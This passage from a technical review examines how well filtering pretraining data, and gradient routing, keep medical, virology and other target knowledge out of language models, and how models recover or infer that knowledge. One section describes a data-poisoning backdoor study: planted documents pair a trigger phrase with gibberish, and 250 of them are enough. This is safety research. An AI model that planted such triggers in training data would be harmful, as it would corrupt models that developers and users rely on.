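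Another method in the comparison helps explain why reserved parameters can absorb missed text. It gave each layer one component for labelled target stories and another for everything else, and only one was active at a time. Deleting the target component helped only when every target story was labelled, because missed stories trained just the ordinary component, which then learned the target domain. In gradient routing, the reserved units also help predict unlabelled stories, so the rest of the model has less to learn from them. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

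They also tried much narrower labels on a 700-million-parameter model, routing only 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved units raised the loss by 1.69 on papers about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first the deletion did more damage to general ability. After they repaired the model with web text and trained it on two of the hazardous-topic papers, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on such papers and 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 words out of the calculation hardly changed the result for the papers, so the labels affected more of the subject than the words themselves. Without a filtered model for comparison, this doesn't show that routing works better than filtering.

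Shilov and colleagues changed which gradients the procedure blocks. The older method stops the training signal as it passes back through the reserved layers, which also disturbs the gradients of other parameters. The newer method computes every gradient normally and then discards the unwanted ones. In the bilingual experiment, the newer method had a lower English loss and a higher Spanish loss than the older one at every share of missed documents tested.

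### Biology left in other Wikipedia articles

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They labelled each article with the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Articles labelled as biology held 3.7 percent of the tokens. A weak filter removed only those articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All models trained for the same number of steps.

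In this test, the filter missed biology in articles with another label, such as an article on a disease that explains how cells work. Because the researchers didn't plant this material, the test is closer to how real filters fail, but nobody knows how much biology stayed in the corpus.

They converted each loss into the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach it. The compute slowdown is the treated model's compute divided by that amount. The table gives the slowdowns implied by their published percentages. A value below 1 means the treated model did better than the unfiltered one.

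| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 20 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Strict filter | 25 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 100 | 1.6 | 1.05 |

The filtered models did slightly better on general subjects because they spent more of their training on those subjects. Gradient masking did slightly worse than no filtering on general subjects and came between the two filters on related sciences. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the target.

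If the model had learned much of the missing biology from the related articles, removing them should have greatly increased the slowdown on biology. The slowdown increased only from 20 to 25, while the model became much worse at the related subjects. Either the related articles contain little of the material in biology articles, or the average loss is too coarse to show what the model learned from them. A few leftover facts would hardly change the loss on whole articles, because most of the words in an article aren't part of any particular fact.

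The slowdown of 100 is very uncertain. It comes from a published saving of 99 percent, which is rounded, so the slowdown could be anywhere from 67 to 200. It also lies outside the range the researchers measured, because the smallest unfiltered model used to fit the conversion had about a 56th of the largest one's compute.

The advantage over filtering nearly disappeared when the researchers trained the models further on a mixture of biology and other articles. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss.

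| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

The model trained with gradient masking was also slightly worse overall, which might have slowed its relearning. To check, the researchers compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had the same loss on general subjects. In this comparison, it needed about as much text to relearn biology as the weak filter's model, and it recovered faster at first. They conclude that gradient masking may have removed some of the biology only superficially. The model therefore probably knew more biology than its higher biology loss suggests.

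None of these experiments tested whether a model could answer questions. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. Their results, measured by loss, support using gradient masking to limit what a small model learns from missed text. They don't show how many missed documents a filtered model must train on before it can answer a question about a fact.

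### French text in GPT-2's training data

A model can also learn from documents that a filter misses by accident. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) filtered non-English pages out of the training corpus for GPT-2, the OpenAI model introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, but about 10 megabytes of French remained. When they gave the model example pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate, it showed some ability to translate.

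Ten megabytes is probably a few million tokens, the same order of magnitude as the 7 million tokens of Spanish that a 99 percent filter would leave in the bilingual corpus. A filter that judges the language of whole pages will keep an English page that quotes a French phrase and explains what it means. A model could learn more about translation from a few such pages than from a much larger amount of French alone.

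The case can't show how much knowledge of French the filter removed, because nobody trained an otherwise identical model without the filter, or one without the remaining 10 megabytes of French. The example sentences in the prompt also gave the model a little French to work from. French and English share many words, so a model that had read no French could still translate some of them.

### Poisoned documents and missed documents

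A few hundred documents can be enough to change how a large model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training corpus. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

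Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text. The poisoning attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

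"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so it couldn't detect moderate changes in the number of documents an attack needs. The minimum could have been 110 for the smallest model and 240 for the largest, and the same attacks would have worked.

In a separate experiment, the researchers resumed training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Whether the model learned to switch again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when their share of the training data ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

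If missed documents worked the same way, filters would need higher recall as corpora grow. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of the 10,000 target documents in a corpus, leaving 100. In a corpus 20 times larger, with about 200,000 target documents, the same filter would leave 2,000. It would need 99.95 percent recall to leave only 100. Shilov and colleagues make this argument in favor of gradient masking, because its leakage fell as their models grew.

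This comparison is uncertain because a planted trigger differs from a fact. The poisoned documents all teach one simple response to one phrase, and ordinary text doesn't train the model to respond to that phrase in any other way. A model asked where Dante was born has to choose Florence over other cities, and it has read his name in many other contexts. It also has to recognise the question when the wording is new, whereas the attack uses the same trigger in training and testing. If a filter misses 250 documents, they will usually state many different facts, with only a few documents for each. Souly and colleagues say they tested a narrow set of behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more documents.

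The amount of other text probably matters when a filter misses only a few documents about a fact, since Wei and colleagues found that models memorised inserted texts less well in a larger corpus. The amount of other text may have mattered so little for poisoning because the poisoned documents were close together. In the largest poisoning run, 250 documents were spread over 260 billion tokens, about 1 billion tokens apart, which left the model little time to forget. Five missed documents in that corpus would be about 50 billion tokens apart. At the forgetting rates that Chang, Park and colleagues measured, a model could lose most of what it gained from each one before reading the next.

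## How the results change with model size

Three groups have trained models of increasing size with and without the target text, and all three found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. Filtering might have been expected to get weaker instead, because a filter with fixed recall misses more target documents as the corpus grows with the model. The groups measured the gap mainly by loss on the target domain, and a growing gap doesn't mean that a large filtered model knows less than a small one.

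### Medical text and models of up to 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They chose it because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that gives close to the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

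The target domain was medicine, including symptoms, treatments, human physiology and disease. Public health, psychiatry and childcare didn't count as medicine, and biology served as a neighbouring subject that the models should keep. The researchers filtered the corpus in three ways:

- Document filtering left out every document that a classifier judged to be medical.
- Token masking kept the medical words in the text, so the model could read them, but didn't train it to predict them.
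- Token removal also replaced each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never read it.

Filtering tokens requires labelling each one. To do this, Rathi and Radford picked out 600 features inside an open 9-billion-parameter model that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if at least two features responded strongly, or if one responded at all and a neighbouring token already had the label. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole corpus.

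The document classifier was more accurate at its task than the token classifier was at its own, with an F1 of 0.94 on web pages compared with 0.89, but it was a worse filter. About 77 percent of documents contained medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18 percent, and only half the tokens in those were medical. Document filtering therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and left medical passages scattered through the rest of the corpus.

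#### How to calculate compute slowdown

A difference in loss is hard to interpret because each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Rathi and Radford therefore reported compute slowdown, the measure used earlier for the Wikipedia models. They plotted the unfiltered models' medical loss against training compute on logarithmic axes and joined the points with straight lines. They then used this curve to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss.

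In an invented example, unfiltered models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute reach medical losses of 4.0, 3.5 and 3.1. A filtered model needs 100 units to reach 3.5, while an unfiltered model needs 10, so the slowdown is tenfold (100 ÷ 10).

The slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. Compute in this series grows with the square of model size, because larger models also train on more text. On medical text, the document-filtered model therefore did about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model about as well as one with 22 million.

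The second comparison is much less certain. The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters and used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the curve below the smallest model.

The loss may also exaggerate how much medical knowledge the token-filtered models lack. Their training never rewarded them for predicting medical words, so they may give those words very low probabilities even when they have learned something about what the words mean. This can't be the whole explanation, because the token-removal model also needed far more medical text than the document-filtered one to catch up with the baseline. But the figure of 7,000 measures how badly the model predicts medical text, and the model could have lost less usable knowledge than that figure suggests.

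Part of the difference between 30 and 7,000 comes from how much medical text each filter caught. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained models of 521 million parameters at a range of thresholds that removed 3 to 50 percent of all tokens. When the two methods did equal damage to medical prediction, token filtering did less damage to biology prediction.

#### What the largest models could answer

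The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance on the two medical exams mentioned earlier. They also did worse than the baseline on the medical parts of MMLU, and token filtering lowered those scores more than document filtering did. Token filtering also lowered biology scores slightly, but none of the models did noticeably worse outside medicine and biology.

In free response, token filtering made correct answers 10 to 20 times rarer and coherent or relevant answers 3 to 4 times rarer. The range for correct answers reflects different figures in the paper's text and a graph caption.

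Some of the published answers show how the models failed. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the filtered models, including the document-filtered one, answered as if "a cold" meant low temperature. But the document-filtered model correctly named blood thinners as a treatment for a clot in an artery, so document filtering had evidently left some medical knowledge in the model.

These exam and free-response results are all for one model size. The trend across sizes is only in loss, so the study does not show whether the filtered models' answers got better or worse as the models grew.

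#### Errors in the labels

The token classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11 percent of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford reversed some of its decisions at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Reversing one decision in ten would raise the disagreement to about 19 percent. The first few added errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors made less difference.

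A developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by lowering the threshold, which removes more medical text but also more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this works better for larger models, which can still learn other subjects from the remaining text. Lowering the threshold still raised the loss on all text, and the tradeoff gets worse as the filter removes more.

Masking that began 40 percent of the way through training was about 10 times less effective than masking from the start. A developer who filters only the later stages should therefore expect a much smaller effect than these slowdowns.

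### Specialist papers and models of up to 5 billion parameters

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the range, training models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They mainly studied GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that develops the gradient routing described in the last section. They also trained a filtered model at every size for comparison, so their results show how the effects of plain filtering change with model size.

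The corpus was mostly educational web pages and computer code, plus some general scientific papers. Four special subjects each made up 0.25 percent of it: papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language. The filtered models trained on the general text and the virology papers, but not on the other three subjects. Because the corpus included general papers, a filtered model's difficulty with a nuclear physics paper couldn't be due just to unfamiliarity with the format of scientific papers.

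GRAM adds a small module for each special subject to every layer of the model. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module, but updates the shared parameters only half the time. Since the developer can switch off any module after training, one training run can stand in for several filtered models, each with different subjects removed.

#### The trend

Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of the unfiltered baseline's training that it took to reach the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 1 means that the filtered model is as good as the baseline, and a lower ratio means that it is worse. A ratio of 0.5 is not equivalent to a compute slowdown of 2 as Rathi and Radford define it, because they compare the filtered model with smaller unfiltered models that have finished training. The compute ratio compares it with an unfiltered model of the same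 size partway through training.

As the models grew, the filtered models' ratio stayed about the same on general text and virology but fell on the three missing subjects. GRAM showed the same pattern. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model gets most of its ability on any subject from general features of language, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned those features, so its further improvement on nuclear physics depends more on text about nuclear physics.

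This explanation is plausible, and it means the gap can widen without the filtered model getting any worse, because the unfiltered model improves faster.

The experiment also withheld only some of the text on these subjects, because the researchers labeled documents by source. A web page about cybersecurity, for example, counted as general text and stayed in the corpus. The results therefore show how much the models needed the specialist papers and the Lisp code, rather than the effect of removing everything on those subjects.

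The researchers trained each model below 2 billion parameters three times, but those at 2 billion and above only once. At 5 billion parameters, they also changed how they combined gradients within each training step, which made GRAM do unexpectedly well on virology at that size. The change probably doesn't explain the trend on the missing subjects. When they tried both procedures at 200 million parameters, GRAM's ratio on those subjects was 0.70 with one and 0.69 with the other. They didn't run this check for plain filtering.

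#### Further training and missing labels

Larger filtered models also seemed more resistant to further training. But Roland and colleagues used about 0.5 million tokens per subject for this training at every model size, while the baseline's training text grew with the model. That amount is about 22 percent of the text on a subject that the smallest baseline was trained on, and 0.2 percent for the largest. Larger models would therefore have recovered a smaller share of the gap even if they were no harder to retrain, and the researchers expected this.

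The researchers also tested incomplete labels on models with 400 million parameters. With half the labels missing, a filter that treated unlabelled text as ordinary text gave a compute ratio of 0.85 on the special subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. This agrees with the earlier experiments on Spanish stories, in which gradient masking worked better than filtering when some text was missed. Since the researchers tested only one size, the comparison doesn't show whether missed text matters more or less in larger models.

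### Viral proteins and models of up to 3 billion parameters

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in models trained on proteins. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, which together made up 4.8 percent of the sequences.

These models train on protein sequences rather than text. The sequences are strings of amino acids, written with an alphabet of about 20 letters, and the models learn by filling in hidden letters instead of predicting the next word. Researchers can identify viral proteins from a database, whereas a text filter has to guess a document's topic. A protein corpus also contains no paraphrases of a missing sequence, while a text corpus might include a newspaper's description of a finding from a missing scientific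 paper. The experiment therefore comes closer to testing a perfect filter than an experiment on web text could.

Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins more with each increase in model size. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised it by 0.161. A filter that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans raised it by 0.102, despite removing 42 times fewer sequences. The loss on other proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered models' at every size.

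In another test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and were scored by how well their ranking of the mutations matched laboratory measurements. A perfect match scores 1 and no relationship scores 0. Filtering made a statistically clear difference on viral proteins at only two model sizes. It lowered the score by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion.

The filtered models got better at this test as they grew, but by less than the unfiltered model. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The score of a model trained without viral proteins, but with the similar non-viral ones, rose by 0.071, or 36 percent as much, though the uncertainty is wide (13 to 60 percent). Both improved by the same amount on non-viral proteins. Filtering therefore had a larger effect in the larger model.

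#### How much training restores the performance

Further training on the withheld sequences restored nearly all the lost performance at every size. It also slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins. The cost of computing time rose with model size, but was less than 80 dollars even for the 3-billion-parameter model, the most expensive case. This doesn't include finding the sequences, but most of the relevant ones are public.

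Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, and they contrast this with Rathi and Radford's finding that the share falls. They had expected larger models to recover with fewer tokens because they learn faster. Larger models did improve more at each step, but they also had a larger gap to close.

The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because the shares are fractions of different totals. Every protein model trained on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share rises whenever recovery needs more tokens. In Rathi and Radford's series, the largest model trained on about 30 times as many tokens as the smallest. Recovery could therefore take 10 times as many tokens in the largest model as in the smallest and still need only a third of the share.

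The protein results fit this explanation. From 150 million to 650 million parameters, the compute needed to recover on one group of viral proteins rose 9 to 16 times. Most of that increase came from the extra compute a larger model uses to process each token, as the number of tokens rose only about 2 to 4 times. If the pretraining text had grown in proportion to model size, as in the medical series, it would have grown 4.3 times, and the tokens needed for recovery would have been a smaller share of it. From 650 million to 3 billion parameters, the published ranges are too wide to tell whether the number of tokens rose.

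For someone trying to restore withheld knowledge, the total resources required matter more than either share. In the protein models, this total rose with size but started so low that it was still trivial at 3 billion parameters.

### What small models can and cannot show

If a model is too small to learn the target facts even from unfiltered data, filtering will show no effect, even if the filter removed everything relevant. Rathi and Radford couldn't use medical exams on their smaller models for this reason, and it probably also explains why filtering had no clear effect on the smaller protein models' mutation scores.

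How well the unfiltered model learned the material can also affect comparisons within a single model. When Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of the 3-billion-parameter protein model, retroviruses accounted for about 78 percent of the measured damage. The unfiltered models had predicted proteins from this family best. In general, the better the unfiltered model predicted a family, the more filtering hurt its predictions for that family. An average across all viral proteins therefore mostly describes the families that the model had learned well.

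The same problem can make a filter seem to work better on larger models. Suppose a filter removes all knowledge of a subject at every size, so the filtered models score 25 percent by guessing. If the unfiltered models score 27, 35 and 50 percent as they grow, the drop from filtering rises from 2 to 10 to 25 points, although the filter works equally well at each size. To learn whether more knowledge gets through in larger models, researchers have to check whether the filtered models' scores rise above chance.

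#### Whether small models predict the effect on larger ones

Loss can show an effect that accuracy does not. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different corpora. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four were selected automatically. They then checked whether the corpora that gave a small model a low loss on a test did the same for the largest model.

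The losses generally agreed closely across model sizes, even for a 57-million-parameter model trained with 175 times less compute than the largest. On two tests, small models' losses predicted the larger model's well, even though the small models were no more accurate than guessing. A small model can thus be useful for comparing training corpora before it can answer any questions.

For the smallest models, trained with 370 times less compute, agreement was high on four of the six tests but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, the two that require factual answers. Agreement also varied from question to question and was lower for SQuAD questions than for HellaSwag questions. Small models therefore seem least reliable for predicting how a change in the corpus affects knowledge of particular facts.

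Khaddaj and colleagues also tested attribution scores on image classifiers. Scores from models 1,000 times smaller than the largest one predicted the largest model's outputs with a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the largest model itself. Both correlations are so low that their closeness is weak evidence about whether a small language model could find the documents that matter to a large one.

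Close agreement on loss also doesn't mean that a change in the corpus has the same effect at both sizes. A correlation compares only the pattern across corpora, and the filtering experiments show that the effect grows with model size. The ten corpora also differed from one another far more than a full corpus differs from a filtered one. Results from small models might predict which of two very different corpora is better for a subject, but not the effect of removing a few thousand documents from one of them.

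#### Safer subjects as substitutes

Rathi and Radford wanted to learn about dangerous capabilities but couldn't afford to train models large enough to have them, so they used medicine as a substitute. Filtering out medicine may have a different effect, because their document classifier judged 18 percent of the corpus to be medical, and text on hazardous biology is probably far rarer. An unfiltered model can therefore learn more about medicine than about a rare subject, so filtering removes more knowledge and would produce a larger measured slowdown.

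Other differences could make medicine harder to remove than a hazardous subject. Everyday pages mention illnesses and treatments in passing, and document filtering misses many of these mentions, while the details of a hazardous subject may appear mainly in specialist papers. It isn't clear which effect would be larger. The 6.9-billion-parameter models trained without hazardous biology text are better evidence on that subject, but they are all the same size, so they can't show how the results change with model size.

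### Extending the trends to larger models

The largest models in these series are small by current standards, and most series cover a limited range of compute. The table includes the hazardous biology experiment for comparison.

| Experiment | Largest filtered model | Its training tokens | Range of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text, Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | about 36 billion | 900-fold |
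| Specialist papers, Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | about 100 billion | 10,000-fold |
| Viral proteins, Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 315 billion | 375-fold |
| Hazardous biology, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | one size only |

Developers of the leading commercial models generally don't publish their sizes, so the exact gap in size between those models and the filtered ones is unknown. BLOOM-176B, released in 2022, had about 25 times as many parameters as the largest filtered model in the table. Training a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5,000 times as much compute as that filtered model, and 40,000 times as much as the largest one trained by Roland and colleagues. Extending their trend that far would mean extrapolating across a wider range than the one they measured.

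The gap in loss widened with model size in three series that differed in subject, filter and measure. If a developer trained a model several times larger than these on a similar corpus with a similar filter, the gap would probably be at least as wide.

The medical series also gives some evidence against the worry that leftover text matters more in larger corpora. The same classifier filtered the text for every model size, so the amount of medical text it missed should have grown about 30-fold from the smallest model to the largest, yet the compute slowdown still increased. Leftover text could still have taught the models a few facts without noticeably changing the average loss.

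The trends can't be used to estimate a specific slowdown for a much larger model. The figure of 7,000 already seems to be an extrapolation beyond the measured range, and extending it to a larger model would mean extrapolating again. The trends also can't be used to predict scores on tests of knowledge, since neither series on text included question-answering tests at more than one size.

The trend in loss could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from examples in its prompt, and they call for experiments on models larger than 7 billion parameters. A more capable model might also infer missing facts from the remaining text. In all three series, filtered models still improved on the withheld subject as they grew, though in some cases more slowly than unfiltered ones, and the measurements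 don't show where that improvement would stop.

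## Knowledge a model can work out from the text that remains

A retrained model may pass a test on withheld material for three reasons. The filter may have left near-copies of the removed text in the corpus. The answer may follow from a general regularity, such as a rule of grammar, that the model learned from other text. Or the remaining documents may contain scattered hints that together imply the fact, although none states it. A better filter would catch the near-copies, but it could do little about regularities and hints without also removing text that is useful for other purposes.

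### Near-copies of removed text

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed texts that a model could reproduce and checked whether a new model could still reproduce them. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 texts. The researchers then deleted these texts from the corpus and trained another model from scratch on the rest.

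When they deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens, the new model could still complete about 40 percent of the texts. The share was similar at all four model sizes. They also used stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token passage that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the texts. With the strictest filter, which deleted passages that shared a run of only five tokens, the model completed about 1 percent.

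That filter also removed 31 percent of the corpus, compared with 1.6 percent for a filter that matched ten tokens and 0.05 percent for removing exact copies. Five tokens are often a common phrase, so most of what the five-token filter deleted probably had nothing to do with the target texts. Some of the fall from 40 to 1 percent may therefore come from losing so much other text.

To find out how the model could complete deleted texts, Liu and colleagues picked a few at random and searched the corpus for passages that differed from them by fewer than 20 edits. Every text they checked had near-copies that the filter had missed. Many of the completed texts came from templates. One genealogy site, for example, uses the same paragraph for different surnames, so a model can complete the page for one family after training on the pages for others. Another completed text was a standard definition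 of dyslexia.

The texts that survived the strictest filter were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Two models trained on other data, one on a separate part of the same web corpus, could complete a larger share of these texts than of those that survived exact filtering. This suggests that the patterns were predictable without any particular document. The researchers found no text that a model had completed by doing anything more inventive than following a pattern or adapting a near-copy.

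The 40 percent isn't an estimate of how much factual knowledge survives, because memorised texts are an unusual sample. To repeat the experiment, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) collected texts that the open model OLMo-2-1B could complete, and many were software licences and other boilerplate. A model can complete a template about a surname without knowing anything about the family. The test can also miss knowledge, since a model may have learned a fact from paraphrases without being able to recite the deleted wording.

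In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to teach existing models a new text of about 250 tokens without showing them a long stretch of it. They trained the models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of the text. When half the tokens in each version were replaced at random, even a model with 500 million parameters learned to recite the whole text. When each version contained an intact 25-token chunk surrounded by random tokens, the models mostly failed. The models evidently combined many imperfect copies of a passage much more easily than they joined separate pieces, which is one reason to worry more about near-copies than about isolated fragments.

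### Grammar learned without direct examples

The evidence on general regularities comes mainly from grammar experiments published in 2024. The models were tiny by current standards, which made it affordable to train many of them and to control exactly what they read.

#### Fifteen constructions removed from Wikipedia

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, wrote 15 filters for an 83-million-token corpus from English Wikipedia. Each filter removed the sentences containing one grammatical construction. One, for example, removed every sentence whose subject includes a prepositional phrase. They then tested whether a model trained on the rest preferred "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" to "A sketch of lights don't appear". The remaining text still had such phrases in objects, and it had simpler sentences from which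 the model could learn that a verb agrees with its subject.

They trained transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Both had about 67 or 68 million parameters. They trained five models with different random seeds for each design and corpus, 160 in all. They also cut every corpus, including the unfiltered one, to the same number of sentences, which avoids the shorter training run that complicated Kandpal and colleagues' experiment.

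*Filtered Corpus Training* calls the effect on grammatical judgements "quite low" for both designs, and Dai and colleagues also describe the effects as generally modest. So the models must have learned much of what they needed from sentences without the construction.

A small drop in accuracy is more informative for some of the 15 constructions than for others. Some filters removed a construction only when it contained particular words. A corpus without "those horses" could still contain "those products", and a model would need to generalize only slightly from one to the other. On other constructions, the unfiltered models had little accuracy to lose. When Dai and colleagues trained models of the same design on the same corpus, their accuracy was typically within half a point of the original models', and on one kind of question it was below chance. If a model fails to learn a construction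 even with examples, removing them can't show what it infers about that construction.

Dai and colleagues also estimated which sentences the models learned from. Across constructions, a median of 5.7 percent of the 60,000 sentences ranked most influential contained the construction itself. The others often shared part of its structure, at a median of 4.7 times the rate in comparable random sentences. For the five constructions with enough direct examples to compare, deleting 60,000 of those examples did less damage than deleting the 60,000 most influential other sentences. The comparison somewhat favours the influential sentences, because the researchers chose the direct examples at random and left any others in the corpus.

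#### A rare phrase

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. They trained 97-million-parameter models on a corpus of 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child experiences. Only 2,448 utterances in the corpus, or 0.02 percent, contained such a phrase. In the test, a model had to rate a correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days".

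Models trained on the full corpus got about 70 percent of the items right. After the researchers removed all 2,448 utterances and repeated other text to keep the training length the same, accuracy fell to 47 percent, averaged over three runs.

The surviving share depends on the floor. Misra and Mahowald take chance to be 6.25 percent, the probability of winning four independent coin flips, which would give a surviving share of 64 percent. But the four comparisons aren't independent, because the correct phrase has the same score in each. If a model gave all five versions random scores, the correct one would come first a fifth of the time. With a floor of 20 percent, the surviving share is:

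*(47 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20) = 54 percent*

The true floor could also be lower than 20 percent, because simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words got every item wrong, even when trained on the full corpus. Under any of these floors, at least half of the ability survived.

Missed examples probably don't explain this. The researchers' search had found 17 of the 18 examples in the last sample they checked by hand. To test how much models could learn from a few leftover examples, they also replaced 300 of the phrases with a scrambled version, such as "a five beautiful days", and left the others in the corpus. The models' scores on either form barely changed. This isn't conclusive, because a model might learn more from 300 examples of a natural phrase than from 300 examples of one that conflicts with the rest of the language, including over 2,000 correct examples of the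 same phrase. Researchers could usefully apply the same control to facts by planting a small number of false statements.

The researchers then looked for the text that made the inference possible. They removed sentences that treat an amount as singular, such as "Five miles is a long way to go", together with phrases like "a few days". This made the rare phrase 36.5 percent less likely on average, while removing a larger amount of random text had much less effect. When the training text included the rare phrase itself, removing the related sentences had less effect.

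Related text could even help more than direct examples. Models trained on a corpus in which every instance of "a beautiful five days" was reordered as "five beautiful a days" scored 37 percent on a matching test of that order, despite over 2,000 examples. Models trained without any instances of "a beautiful five days" scored 47 percent on the real phrase. The rest of English supports the real phrase but not the scrambled one, which the models had to learn from its examples alone.

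Models may fail to infer knowledge from related text, even knowledge of grammar. According to Dai and colleagues, *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) found only weak generalisation of this kind. Dai and colleagues also cite studies of constructions for which it failed.

### Why a birthplace is harder to infer than a rule

A grammar rule affects so many sentences that removing one construction leaves most of the evidence for the rule in place. Subject-verb agreement, for example, helps predict words on nearly every page of English, and a model that has learned it can apply it to a kind of subject that never appeared in its training text. Grammar tests are also less demanding, because the model usually has to choose between only two versions of a sentence, whereas a question about a birthplace may have thousands of plausible answers.

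One way to tell whether a fact can be inferred from the remaining corpus is to ask whether that corpus would be different if the fact were different. Deeb and Roger apply this standard to a model's parameters. If an obscure person had been born in the next town, perhaps only the documents stating the birthplace would have changed. Once a filter removes those documents, a model can only guess the birthplace from the person's name or country. Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays were facts of this kind, and training a model on some of them barely helped it with the others.

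Dante's birthplace is easier to infer, although it looks like the same kind of fact. If he had been born in Siena, accounts of his family, political career and exile would probably differ. A filter that removed every statement of his birthplace would leave those accounts in the corpus. This is another reason, besides missed documents, why common facts are hard to remove.

Many facts in chemistry follow from other facts. The alcohol 1-propanol boils at about 97°C, and 1-pentanol, which has two more carbon atoms, boils at about 138°C. A model that had never read the boiling point of 1-butanol, the alcohol between them in the series, could take the midpoint, 117.5°C, and be within a degree of the true value. To prevent this, a filter would have to remove the boiling points of the neighbouring alcohols too, but a model might still work from molecular weights or the general trend. Each extra removal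 also takes away knowledge that has other uses.

Because of this difference, the name-matching experiments provide only limited evidence about hazardous knowledge. They mostly removed facts such as birthplaces and occupations, which are largely arbitrary. A technical subject includes both arbitrary details, such as the name of a strain or product, and consequences of general principles. A filter could lower a model's score on the details while leaving much of its ability to work out the consequences.

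### Facts pieced together from scattered evidence

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can work out a fact that no single training document reveals. It trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on large numbers of small clues and asked them what the clues implied. In the main example, the training text gave distances between "City 50337" and other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Several of these distances together are enough to identify the city as Paris.

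The test didn't allow written reasoning, and the prompt contained none of the clues, so the models had to combine the clues during training or while producing the answer. The table gives GPT-3.5's results on all five tasks.

| Each clue in the training text | What the model had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A distance or direction between a hidden city and a known one | The name of the city | Right 56% of the time |
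| An input to a hidden function, with its output | A definition of the function | Succeeded on most simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
| Outcomes of tossing a biased coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but clearly influenced by the true bias |
| Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than the comparison score |
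| Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

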